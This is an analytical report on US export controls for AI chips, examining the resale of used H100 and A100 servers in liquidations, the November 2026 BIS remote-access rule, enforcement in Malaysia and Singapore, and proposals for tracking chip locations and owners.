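The wording of the Bureau of Industry and Security's January 2026 policy on H200-class exports to China does not exclude used chips. The policy requires a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H100 meets both limits, with a TPP of about 15,800 and a bandwidth of about 3,350 gigabytes per second, as does the weaker A100.

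The conditions would be very hard for a trustee to meet. The applicant must state how many units of the model have been shipped to American customers and show that exports to China will not exceed half the total computing power of those units. A liquidator with 1,000 H100s doesn't have those figures, although Nvidia does. The applicant must also certify that the exports won't delay orders from customers in the United States. That would be difficult in a shortage like the one in late 2026, when American companies would probably be bidding for the same chips. The policy also requires that the model was "commercially available" in January 2026, and it is unclear whether the A100, sold mainly second-hand, met that condition.

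An independent American laboratory must also run tests in the United States on a sample from every shipment. The laboratory checks the chips' performance but does not have to investigate their previous owners. The Chinese recipient must describe its security and its procedures for screening remote users. BIS expected the policy to bring in only about 100 more license applications a year, which suggests that it had manufacturers and large exporters in mind rather than brokers with mixed lots.

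Under the policy President Trump announced in December 2025, the government would permit sales in exchange for a 25% fee, according to an article on the legal news site JD Supra. BIS's rule does not mention the fee, so a trustee cannot tell from the rule whether selling a used chip would incur it.

In the five-sale example, the trustee in Texas could in principle apply to sell the H100 server directly to an approved company in Shenzhen and have BIS consider the request on its merits. The German firm and the Dubai reseller could not, even for the same buyer, because the policy does not cover chips already abroad.

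## The November 2026 licensing rule and enforcement in Southeast Asia

Until November 2026, a liquidator in Malaysia could sell H100 servers to an ordinary local company without a US license. That sale now requires one under the Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim final rule that took effect on November 19. The same sale in Germany still needs no license. Two parts of the rule matter for second-hand hardware. One covers five countries where BIS thinks chips are especially likely to be diverted, and the other covers data centers that rent computing power to Chinese companies.

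### A Malaysian liquidator and two buyers

Anyone who sends advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, or transfers them within one of those countries, now needs a license. The Secretary of Commerce can add more countries. The requirement does not apply if the company receiving the chips, or its ultimate parent, is headquartered in the United States. According to Morrison Foerster, this exemption covers ultimate consignees and end users, and whoever exports, reexports or transfers the chips must report the transaction.

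Suppose a neocloud near Kuala Lumpur fails and its liquidator has 100 servers to sell, each with eight H100s. The best offer comes from a Malaysian cloud company. The servers would stay in Malaysia, perhaps in the same racks, but the end user would change, so the sale would count as an in-country transfer. The liquidator must get a license before completing the sale, even if the servers entered the country lawfully without one.

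The next offer comes from the Malaysian subsidiary of an American cloud company. That sale needs no license, but the liquidator has to find out where the buyer's ultimate parent is headquartered and report the deal. The US government then has the second owner's name, which it would not normally get from a sale between two companies in Texas.

The table extends the example to other buyers, assuming that each wants the servers for its own use, that nobody is on a restricted list and that no Chinese company will rent the chips.

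| Buyer of the H100 servers | US license needed? |
|---|---|
| Malaysian company, in Malaysia | Yes |
| US company's subsidiary, in Malaysia | No, if the liquidator reports the deal |
| Japanese company's subsidiary, in Malaysia | Yes |
| The Japanese parent, for a data center in Japan | No |
| Chinese company's subsidiary, in Malaysia | Yes, and BIS presumes that it will refuse |
| Company in Texas, for use there | No |

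The Japanese company can move the servers to Japan without a license but needs one to run them where they are. The rule, which is meant to prevent chips from being diverted, therefore gives some bidders a reason to move them.

An American headquarters is also weak evidence that a buyer is honest. Hao Global and Janford Realtor were both American companies. If a similar company set up a Malaysian subsidiary and claimed to be the end user, it would appear to qualify for the exemption. Investigators could start from the buyer's name in the liquidator's report, but they might not read the report until the servers were gone.

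Speedmatrix, Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, owns the largest stock of hardware likely to test the rule. Even where its Entity List designation would allow a sale to a Malaysian company, the November rule requires a license.

### What the exemption could cost creditors

The exemption narrows the pool of buyers who can pay and take delivery at once. Whether creditors lose money depends on who the excluded bidders are. In an open auction, the price tends to stop near the most that the second-highest bidder would pay. Suppose four companies want the 100 servers and would pay at most $200,000, $190,000, $175,000 and $160,000 for each. With all four bidding, the price is about $190,000. If only American-owned companies can bid, it changes as follows:

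| American-owned bidders | Approximate price per server | Creditors' loss on 100 servers |
|---|---|---|
| Those willing to pay $200,000 and $190,000 | $190,000 | None |
| Those willing to pay $200,000 and $175,000 | $175,000 | $1.5 million |
| Only the one willing to pay $160,000 | At most $160,000 | At least $3 million |

The liquidator could instead accept a Malaysian company's offer on condition that BIS grants a license. Suppose that offer is $190,000 per server and an American-owned company will pay $175,000 now. Storage and insurance during the wait cost $5,000 per server, and if BIS refuses, the liquidator can sell for only $155,000 because the chips have aged and the first American bidder has bought others. If *p* is the probability of approval, waiting pays off on average when

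190,000*p* + 155,000(1 − *p*) − 5,000 > 175,000

which requires a probability above 71%. A liquidator has little basis for judging whether the odds are that good, because the rule has been in force for only a few weeks. Many would probably take the lower offer, and American-owned bidders who understand this can offer less.

These prices are invented, and no sale under the rule is known yet. In the shortage of late 2026, American companies may well be the highest bidders anyway. Part of any loss may also be money that only a smuggler would have paid, since smugglers can outbid honest buyers for loose servers.

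A liquidator could try to avoid the problem by selling the failed company's shares and leaving the servers in place. But it is as unclear in Malaysia as in Germany whether such a sale needs a license, and the buyer would take on the company's debts and history.

### Renting repossessed chips to Chinese customers

The other part of the rule adds section 744.24 to the EAR. It requires a license to export, reexport or transfer advanced chips if the party doing so knows the chips will go into a data center that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in Macau or a D:5 country. "Significant" means a total processing performance (TPP) above 12,000,000. BIS will review applications case by case.

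An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800, so about 760 H100s, or 95 eight-chip servers, would reach the threshold. So would about 2,400 A100s, a quarter of the number in the cluster that Core 4 Solutions listed on eBay. The limit applies to the computing power that the restricted customers can use, so a neocloud with 1,024 H100s could rent about three-quarters of its chips to those customers and stay below the limit. Morrison Foerster points out that an operator can't avoid the limit by splitting the chips among several sites if the sites are "linked", meaning networked to share work as a single system.

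For years, BIS did not treat this kind of rental as an export. Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a law firm's summary, traces that position to a January 2009 advisory opinion, which BIS reaffirmed in 2014. The new rule keeps much of that position but applies a license requirement to the chips, based on what their owner plans to do with them.

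The rule also requires a license if a data center begins to provide restricted customers with significant computing power after the chips have arrived. The owner, the operator or whoever else makes the transfer must get the license. According to Morrison Foerster, this applies even if the person who now has the chips took no part in the original export.

The change-of-use provision could be the most important part of the rule for lenders. Suppose an American fund has lent money to a neocloud in Japan with 2,000 H100s, all rented to Japanese companies. The chips arrived lawfully and without a license. The neocloud defaults, the fund takes over the data center, and the largest customer leaves. A Chinese AI company then offers to rent 1,000 of the chips.

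The fund needs a license before it can accept the offer because 1,000 H100s have a TPP of about 15.8 million. It needs one even though the machines would not move and the fund never exported anything. The rule also covers indirect access, so the fund would still need a license to rent to a middleman if it knew who the middleman was acting for.

The fund could rent the Chinese company 750 chips instead, as long as no other restricted customer was using the site. It could also rent out any number of chips for "commercial recommender systems", the software that chooses what online shoppers and social media users see, because the rule exempts them. Otherwise it would have to apply for a license or find another tenant.

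A lender who takes over a data center that already serves Chinese companies above the threshold has a more urgent problem. Operators that were providing such services before the rule was published must get a license by February 17, 2027, 90 days after the rule's effective date, or "face future export restrictions". Even if the borrower has a license, the lender can't take over that license without BIS's written approval.

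A lender valuing the data center also can't assume that the legality of its past deployments is settled. Morrison Foerster says the rule makes "contestable assertions" about whether earlier deployments for Chinese companies were legal. Hogan Lovells' *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement for exports* notes that BIS's assurance in May that operators could keep using their chips lasts only "until further notice".

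The rule largely does not affect lenders in the United States. If xAI's lenders had taken over the Colossus cluster in Memphis, they could apparently have rented it to a Chinese company without this license, because nobody would have exported or reexported the chips or transferred them within a foreign country. By contrast, both parts of the rule apply to the planned Indonesian data center whose bankers were unsure how to structure a claim on its chips, so after a default its lenders would need one license to rent more than about 760 H100s' worth of computing power to its Chinese users and another to sell the chips to most local buyers.

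The rule therefore makes it harder for a lender in Southeast Asia to keep a failed data center running. If Chinese companies were the only tenants who could fill it, a refused license would leave the lender with idle servers and rent to pay, and the lender would probably sell the servers in lots.

### BIS's reasons and the objections

BIS calls the data center control "a logical extension of existing controls". Chinese companies already needed a license to buy these chips anywhere in the world, and the rule aims to stop them from renting the same computing power. BIS argues that the companies could use this power to train AI models that help design weapons, conduct cyberattacks or spread disinformation. In the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), the committee's Republican chairman, John Moolenaar, welcomed the rule for closing loopholes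 that China had exploited for years.

BIS cites a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion" for the five countries. Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) objects that the rule does not present the evidence for each country. The public record supplies some of that evidence for Southeast Asia. Megaspeed built its business there, and the hardware in the Super Micro and Janford Realtor cases allegedly passed through the region.

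Brazil is harder to explain, because none of the known smuggling prosecutions involves it. The Brazilian Report's *Washington makes Brazil ask permission for AI chips* (2026) suggests that the most likely reason is a project under construction in the port of Pecém, apparently a data center for TikTok, which China's ByteDance founded. If so, BIS was probably more worried about who would use the chips than about smuggling, and section 744.24 already covers who uses them.

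Investors reacted quickly to the possible cost. Shares in MN Holdings, a Malaysian company in the data center business, fell by as much as 19.35% on November 17, according to EconoTimes' *Malaysian Data Center Stocks Fall After U.S. AI Chip Rule* (2026). One day's low is poor evidence of lasting damage, but Malaysia has a lot at stake, having attracted nearly $100 billion of data center investment since 2021, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). A license requirement is also harder on a small buyer than on a large one with its own export lawyers. The Star's *Clearer US chip rules sought* (2026) reports calls for clearer guidance and support for affected companies.

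Nobody outside the government had a chance to raise such problems beforehand. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, reports that the Commerce Department issued the 132-page rule without the usual notice and comment. The public can comment until January 19, 2027, two months after the rule took effect. BIS, which has to enforce the rule, may not have been its main author. BIS states in its press release that the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council.

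Bureaucracy Times also asks how much of the diversion problem new licenses can solve and how much depends on enforcing earlier rules. Smuggling chips to China was already illegal before November, but for new hardware, the rule adds a useful check on shipments like those in the Earthmade case. An exporter to Malaysia or Singapore must now apply for a license first or claim the American exemption, so BIS can ask about the buyer and customs officers can look for the license or exemption claim.

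The rule adds much less control over servers already in Malaysia. A local sale crosses no border, so there is no US export filing to check. BIS learns of the sale only if the seller applies for a license, reports an exempt deal or gets caught. Court-appointed liquidators will probably comply once they know about the rule, because they work in public and answer to creditors. A broker who buys one rack from them and sells it privately is much less likely to comply, and no American official can stop the sale as it happens.

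### Malaysia's permit rule

The November rule also pressures governments in the region to help enforce it. Countries that "tolerate evasion" could face import restrictions, further license requirements and a lower status under US export controls.

More than a year earlier, on July 14, 2025, Malaysia's trade ministry announced that all exports, transshipments and transits of US-origin advanced AI chips would need a permit under the Strategic Trade Act, effective immediately (The Star, *Malaysia tightens export controls on US-origin AI chips*, 2025). In the summer of 2026, Malaysia notified the World Trade Organization that it still licensed these exports (WTO, *Malaysia #11044 (v.1)*, 2026).

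The directive behind the announcement is much narrower. An exporter must notify the ministry 30 days in advance only if it knows or has reasonable grounds to suspect that the chips may go to a "restricted activity". Under Malaysian law, that means work on weapons of mass destruction or dealings with people engaged in it. Baker McKenzie's *Malaysia introduces new export control directive for advanced AI chips* questions whether the ministry would scrutinize a sale to a Chinese technology company for ordinary commercial AI. Rahmat Lim's *Malaysia implements export control measures on advanced AI chips* (2025), from a Malaysian law firm, reaches a similar conclusion from the directive's plain wording, but acknowledges that the ministry may demand notice in every case.

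Under the ministry's public statement, every server that leaves Malaysia needs a permit. But under the directive, a liquidator who ships servers to a Shenzhen internet company, with no reason to suspect they will be used for weapons, breaks US law but may not break Malaysia's. Where the directive does apply, a company that knowingly fails to give notice faces a fine of up to 20 million ringgit, and an individual faces up to ten years in prison.

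The directive copies the American thresholds and applies wherever the chips were made. A permit application must include the manufacturer's classification of the chip and a reexport license from the country of origin, so Malaysia in effect leaves decisions about exports to China to BIS. The license requirement makes little sense for harmless shipments, such as a sale of the servers to a company in Germany, because the United States requires no license for them and the liquidator has none to attach. The ministry presumably has some way of handling this, but a liquidator would have to ask.

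Neither reading covers a sale inside Malaysia, because the directive applies only to exports, transshipments and transits. The Malaysian liquidator's sale to a local cloud company needs US permission, but the directive does not require Malaysian permission. *MITI directive on export, transshipment and transit of advanced artificial intelligence chips*, a Malaysian law firm's commentary, mentions proposed amendments to the Strategic Trade Act but does not suggest that they would control domestic resale.

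Malaysian officials may not know who owns the chips in their country. On December 1, 2026, the trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, told parliament that officials lacked proper records of the customers and asked the United States for the names of companies importing Nvidia's chips, according to The News International's *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list* (2026). Even a complete list would cover only the first owners, and an importer whose servers were sold in a liquidation might no longer exist by the time officials looked for them.

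Malaysia's political position is also unsettled. In November, Johari said that data center operators should comply with the American rule, and the government planned to notify 117 approved projects once it officially received the requirements (Malaysiakini, *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports*, 2026). It also wanted Washington to explain how the rule treats data center services to third parties (The Star, *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, investigates alleged re-exports*, 2026). The government was looking into Megaspeed's hardware and promised a wider review of AI chip shipments with help from customs (Alhadjri and Zain, *Malaysia to review AI chip shipments for illegal re-exports, says deputy minister*, 2026).

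Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim then accepted the rule for American companies but rejected limits on investors from elsewhere, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026). The five-country requirement does almost the opposite, since it exempts American-owned buyers and restricts all others. If Anwar's position became policy, the United States could require a license for a liquidator's sale to a Japanese bidder when Malaysia's government thought the United States had no right to restrict that sale.

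### Singapore's fraud charges

Singapore has gone further than Malaysia in prosecuting chip cases, using its fraud law. Its best-known case concerns the Aperia Group, a Singapore cloud business. In July 2026, prosecutors charged or prepared to charge three Aperia companies, a fourth company called Luxuriate Your Life, and four people, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips case* (2026). The four people include Aperia's chief executive, chief financial officer and head of sales.

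The charges allege that the three Aperia executives conspired to deceive Dell, Super Micro and Asus between November 2023 and February 2025 by telling them that an Aperia company would be the end user of the servers. Li Ming, who controlled Luxuriate Your Life, allegedly told Super Micro that his company would keep its servers and lease them to others. Investigators say that servers from Dell and Super Micro went to the Singapore companies and then to Malaysia, and that they probably contained items under US export control. The charges do not cover where the servers went after Malaysia.

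The police began investigating after an anonymous tip. They have barred the disposal of a bungalow worth about S$55 million and seized about S$1 million from bank accounts. Together, these assets are worth roughly $44 million. Three of the accused were first charged in February 2025, so the case has taken well over a year. The allegations remain unproved.

Tom's Hardware reported that in November 2026 Singapore charged a Chinese national who is an executive over purchases of 917 servers that may contain Nvidia chips. At eight chips each, the servers would hold about 7,300 chips. The report's headline calls the servers "smuggled", but its text refers only to "questionable purchases".

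Singapore's government says it does not condone companies using their links to Singapore to get around other countries' export controls. It is also talking with US officials about "trusted access" to chips for Singapore companies, according to AsiaOne's *US chip export control* (2026). If those talks led to an exemption like the American one, a liquidator in Singapore would have more bidders.

To charge fraud, prosecutors need a false statement to a seller, but they don't have to prove that anyone broke American law or that the servers reached China. Dell and Super Micro ask their customers who the end user will be, so a customer who means to pass the servers on has to lie to them. A liquidator in Singapore who asked for a written end-use statement would expose a dishonest buyer to the same risk of a fraud charge. If a second-hand dealer never asks, the buyer has no need to lie, and prosecutors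 may have no fraud to charge.

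## Tracking a chip after it has been sold

A bill of sale shows who bought a server, but not where it is now. Officials and sellers can check its location in several ways, including visiting the building and timing a signal from the chip. Most of these methods depend on knowing who currently owns the chip, so they work less well after it has been resold.

### Visits and serial numbers

The traditional method is the end-use check. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes how a thorough visit to a data center would work. The company first sends the inspectors its export license, a list of serial numbers, a map of its racks and proof that the chips arrived. On site, the inspectors compare a random sample of serial numbers with the list. The inspectors should also check that the machines run, because replicas allegedly passed an audit in the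 Super Micro case. For stronger proof, they can have a running chip identify itself with its built-in cryptographic key.

This comparison needs an accurate list, which BIS often lacks. Its records come from license applications and export filings, which show everything shipped to a company but not what the company still has. Data centers that BIS has approved in advance under its Validated End User program must keep inventory logs and report twice a year, but the general record-keeping rules don't require such logs. A visit can still be useful without a list, for example if the building is plainly too small for the chips its owner bought.

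After a liquidation, inspectors who visit the original site may find that the chips are gone because they were lawfully sold. They then need the new owner's name and address, which nobody has to give BIS if the sale took place inside the United States. If a refurbisher has split the lot among forty buyers, inspectors have to make forty visits instead of one.

BIS would struggle to make that many. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes the agency's resources as "extremely constrained", and Avellar and Grunewald doubt that the $450 million the administration has requested for BIS in 2027 would close the gap. A count of officers and yearly visits would be more informative than either description, because it would show how likely a given data center is to be inspected.

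Avellar and Grunewald therefore favor methods that need fewer government staff. Independent auditors could make some of the visits, although BIS has no system for accrediting them. An auditor could also direct a live video tour, telling the data center's staff which racks to open. A trustee could arrange this tour before a sale, while the servers are still running and the staff who know them still work there.

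Another proposal is to have the chips come to the inspectors. BIS would pick serial numbers at random and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to a nearby US embassy or consulate. This would add little to the work of a data center, which already replaces faulty chips. In a study of 1,056 A100s and H100s that Avellar and Grunewald cite, the operators replaced about 0.45% a year, or nine in every 2,000. The chance that every requested chip turns up is

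(1 − share of chips missing)^(number of chips requested)

Return requests are best at detecting large diversions. If 37% of a company's chips were gone, which is the worst reading of the gap in Megaspeed's numbers, the company would have only a 1% chance of producing all ten chips in a random sample. If 1% were gone, it would have a 90% chance, and BIS would need to request about 300 chips for a 95% chance of finding at least one missing.

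### What the manufacturer can find out

Nvidia and the server makers know their direct customers, but many chips pass through distributors and then resellers. Avellar and Grunewald name only three major distributors, TD Synnex, Ingram Micro and Arrow Electronics, but there are many small resellers around the world. Avellar and Grunewald consider it unfeasible to follow every chip's paperwork through this network, and would use document checks mainly on direct sales by American companies and their subsidiaries.

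In 2026 Nvidia more than halved the number of Asian customers authorized to buy its AI chips, according to The Standard's *Nvidia halves Asia buyer list in China chip crackdown FT reports*, which cites three people familiar with the matter. Nvidia's review covered Singapore, Malaysia and Japan. Neoclouds were prominent among the companies that failed it, though they can reapply after making changes. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia slashes list of authorized customers in Asia* reports that Nvidia sent field inspectors and called the companies' customers to check that the businesses were genuine.

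The approved list does not govern sales of used chips. A neocloud that Nvidia has rejected can still bid at a liquidation sale without the trustee knowing about the rejection. Rejecting neoclouds may also lead to more liquidations, because a neocloud that can't buy new chips will find it harder to keep customers and repay loans. Nvidia could help by telling trustees whether a bidder has passed its review, but no known rule requires it to.

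Nvidia can also refuse to support a chip. Jensen Huang has argued that smuggled data centers are a dead end because nobody can service, update or support them, according to The Next Web's *Nvidia builds a white list*. The repair shops in Shenzhen weaken this argument, at least for older servers.

Manufacturers can learn about later owners from support requests. An owner who wants a repair has to provide a serial number and an address, which the manufacturer can compare with its record of the original sale. But the manufacturer hears only from owners who ask for help, and those whose chips are out of warranty have less reason to ask.

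### A registry of owners

Return requests would work only if BIS knew whom to ask. Avellar and Grunewald propose a central registry of serial numbers and owners, ideally covering both US exports and reexports from other countries. BIS could use it to choose which chips to request and to compare what different companies report about the same machine. A registry could be the most useful of these tools for second-hand hardware, because it could link a server's current owner to its original buyer even after several resales.

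The registry would need an update after every sale, however. If 5% of the entries went out of date each year because owners sold chips lawfully and nobody told BIS, about 14% would be wrong after three years. If BIS requested ten chips at random, it would have a nearly 80% chance of finding at least one wrong entry. BIS would spend much of its time investigating lawful sales, and a missing chip would no longer be much of a warning sign.

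To keep the registry accurate, a seller would have to report each buyer, and the buyer would have to confirm the purchase. The trustee would make the report in a bankruptcy, and the lender would make it in a repossession. The bankruptcy court could require the report before a sale is completed, but it couldn't impose that condition on a broker's later resales. Owners outside the United States could also refuse to cooperate, and Avellar and Grunewald acknowledge that some foreign governments may not help.

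### Timing a reply from the chip

Location verification doesn't require anyone to know the owner. It uses the time a chip takes to answer a message:

1. A trusted "landmark" server at a known location sends the chip a challenge, which is a new random number each time.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key that no other chip has, and sends back the result.
3. The server checks the signature to confirm which chip replied, and measures how long the round trip took.
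4. It converts that time into the greatest distance the signal could have covered.

Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so

maximum distance = (round-trip time ÷ 2) × 200 kilometers per millisecond

If a signal's round trip takes 10 milliseconds, it travels for at most 5 milliseconds each way, so the chip is within 1,000 kilometers of the server. The chip is probably much closer, because cables rarely run straight and both the network equipment and the chip add delay. Using several landmark servers can narrow the area further, since the chip has to be within range of all of them. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes combining measurements this way.

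If the landmark server is in Singapore, the nearest part of China with large cities is the island province of Hainan, nearly 2,000 kilometers away. A chip that replies within 10 milliseconds can't be that far away, but one that takes 30 milliseconds could be up to 3,000 kilometers away, a range that includes much of southern China. The slower chip might equally be in a Malaysian data center with a poor connection, because the reply time only sets a maximum distance.

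The method is least useful near borders. A landmark server in Hanoi, roughly 150 kilometers from China, could show that a chip was outside China only if the chip replied within about 1.5 milliseconds. Ordinary network delays can easily exceed that. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates the method as highly feasible but "relatively low precision". An engineer quoted by TechSpot expected it to identify the country a chip is in, which is usually enough for export control.

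The method suits used hardware because a chip keeps the same key when it is sold, so an H100 can respond to the same challenge under its fifth owner as under its first. But the new owner has to keep the chip online and the software working, and somebody has to keep sending challenges. A failed neocloud's servers stop replying when someone disconnects them, and they may sit in a broker's warehouse for months. BIS would learn little about them while they were being sold and shipped, and the missing replies would not be evidence of smuggling.

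The reply also doesn't show who owns or uses the chip. If a Malaysian liquidator sold servers to a local company without the US license that the November 2026 rule requires, the chips might stay in the same racks and reply as before. A registry could expose the sale if someone reported it. Without a report, a timing check could still confirm that the servers were in Malaysia.

Avellar and Grunewald rate location verification as highly effective, but they don't consider any method impossible to evade. They suggest using it for continuous monitoring and sending inspectors when something looks wrong. A registry would help here too by recording where each chip is supposed to be.

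### The Chip Security Act and Nvidia's software in December 2026

Congress was close to requiring some form of tracking. Lawmakers introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it unanimously in March 2026. By July it was one of three chip bills expected in the Senate's annual defense bill, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (Office of Sen. Jim Banks, 2026). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose approval was needed, agreed on December 3 to attach all three to the final defense package. Congress has passed a defense package every year for more than half a century, but as of December 4 it had not passed this one.

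The most detailed version is *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), which Representative Bill Huizenga offered to the House defense bill on June 28. The final wording may differ. The amendment would give the Commerce Department a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on controlled data center chips exported, reexported or transferred within a foreign country. The mechanism could be a timing check, a periodic audit, a declaration by a trusted company, usually an American one, that all its chips are accounted for, or another method Commerce accepts.

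Used chips are not exempt. If a German company sold its old H100s to another German company after the rules took effect, the sale would be an in-country transfer, so the chips would need a mechanism even if they had none when new. But the text would not apply to chips inside the United States. If a server passed from a trustee in Texas through two American owners to a German firm, the requirement would first apply when the server was shipped to Germany.

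A declaration would be hard to maintain through a bankruptcy. The company making it has to certify that it has continuous control over the chips, including their repair and disposal. A failed neocloud can't promise that about servers a trustee is auctioning, and the buyer may not be a company that Commerce trusts to make the same declaration. An audit is tied to the end user's approved site, so it would also have to start again at the new site, while a timing check could continue after the sale.

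Huizenga's text does not mention trustees or lenders. It leaves Commerce to clarify who must comply, but would let it demand information from anyone involved in selling or distributing a chip bound for a foreign country. Commerce could use that information to keep a record of each chip's location and current end user. In the blog post *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026), a critic with no legal training, argues that such a record should be compulsory. That would help with used chips in particular, but would still leave out domestic owners because chips in the United States are exempt.

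The bill has become weaker. The May 2025 version gave Commerce 180 days to impose the first requirements. Rehman quotes the March 2026 text, under which the final rule "includes" a duty to report chips that fail verification. Under Huizenga's June text, the rule only "may include" one. Rehman objects that the audits would be "periodic" rather than random or at very short notice. If the bill became law in December 2026, the first requirements could take until December 2027, and any stronger ones until about the end of 2030. Many of the A100s now on the used market may be out of service by then.

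Nvidia has moved faster with its own software. In December 2025 it announced Fleet Intelligence, a tool that lets customers monitor their chips across data centers and could indicate which country the chips are in, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026). Using it was optional. Faisal reports that Nvidia announced on November 30, 2026, that neocloud customers outside the United States would have to adopt it and that it can track chips for US government audits.

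This requirement covers the companies most likely to fail, but a buyer at a liquidation sale may have no contract with Nvidia. Older chips may also be left out. Avellar and Grunewald report that Nvidia's location checks were due to appear first on its Blackwell chips, while liquidators in the next few years will probably sell many H100s and A100s.

| Measure | Does it cover chips already sold? | Is it voluntary? | Duty on a reseller or trustee |
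|---|---|---|---|
| Chip Security Act (not yet law) | Yes, if someone exports them or transfers them abroad after the rules start | No | Likely for foreign sales, but Commerce would decide; none for sales inside the United States |
| Fleet Intelligence | Unclear for chips that customers already have | Not for neoclouds outside the United States | None known |
| Nvidia's approved-buyer list | No | Nvidia adopted it by choice | None |
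| Stop Stealing Our Chips Act (passed by the Senate in May 2026) | Yes | Yes, it rewards people who report illegal exports | None |

The last of these could matter more for liquidations than its modest aim suggests. *Warner, Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China* (2026), from Sen. Mark Warner's office, describes a program at BIS to pay whistleblowers. A failed neocloud's former employees may know where its servers went and may have little loyalty to the seller. The other two bills in the defense package do not track chips. The AI Overwatch Act would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, and the MATCH Act would restrict chipmaking equipment.

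### Objections to location verification

The chip industry's main public objection is that the technology isn't ready. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a Democratic sponsor of the bill and a former chip designer, says Nvidia's representatives privately told him, "yeah, of course we can do this." Newsroom America notes that the representatives never put this in writing and that Nvidia did not respond when asked to confirm the remark.

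The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, says Nvidia has already described software-based location checks as "technically feasible to develop". It also points to working prototypes on H100s, and *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (Dorsey, 2026) cites demonstrations on the same chip. Trade associations want proof that the method works across a global deployment before the law requires it. The Action Fund calls this a catch-22, because only deploying the method could provide that proof.

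The prototypes show that a chip can answer a timed challenge, but not how many false alarms a hundred thousand chips would produce in ordinary data centers. No results from a pilot on that scale are publicly known. A trial on neoclouds' chips in Singapore and Malaysia would provide better evidence than either side of the debate has now, and it should include servers that change owners during the trial.

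The supporters have the stronger case on cost. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that software development would cost under $1 million and the landmark servers $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. Spread over a million chips, the servers would cost $2.50 to $12.50 per chip each year, which is trivial compared with the price of even a used A100. Audits would cost more because people have to visit the sites.

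The government's costs would also be small. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that BIS would need the equivalent of ten more full-time employees, at a total cost of $12 million through 2031. These employees would write rules, process licenses, look for unlicensed exporters and prepare reports, so the estimate doesn't seem to include a larger force of inspectors. The office also expects companies to have the required information "readily available", which is a fair assumption for Nvidia but less so for a trustee whose bankrupt company kept poor records.

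Privacy is a concern because competitors could learn a lot about a company from where it keeps its chips and how many it has. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund says that location checks protect privacy and do not enable government surveillance. That is plausible for the timing check, which needs only the chip's identity and a rough distance, not the customer's data or AI models. A registry of every chip's owner and location would be much more sensitive, and BIS would have to protect it from leaks.

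Any software that answers messages from outside could introduce a security flaw. Customers may also fear that a system for locating chips could later be used to switch them off. Reuters reported that Foster's original plan in 2025 included preventing unlicensed chips from starting up. Huizenga's text does not direct Commerce to require a kill switch, hardware changes or anything that would meaningfully weaken a chip's cybersecurity. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* describes similar protections in an earlier draft. These limits should reassure lenders as well as users, because a chip that someone else could disable would be poor collateral.

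Foreign customers may still prefer hardware that Washington can't monitor, and some might buy Chinese chips instead. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund argues that tracking would help American exports, because BIS could approve more sales if it could see where the chips went. Huizenga's text supports this argument only in part, because it asks Commerce to recommend looser export rules for chips with a security mechanism but doesn't require it to adopt them. *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support* (Perlo, 2026) reports that companies specializing in tracking sensitive shipments back the bill, though they may gain business from it.

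Buyers of used chips might be easier to persuade of the value of location checks than buyers of new ones. A server with an unbroken record of verified locations would be less likely to have an unlawful history, and cautious bidders might pay more for it. A trustee would then have a financial reason to keep the checks running until the sale.
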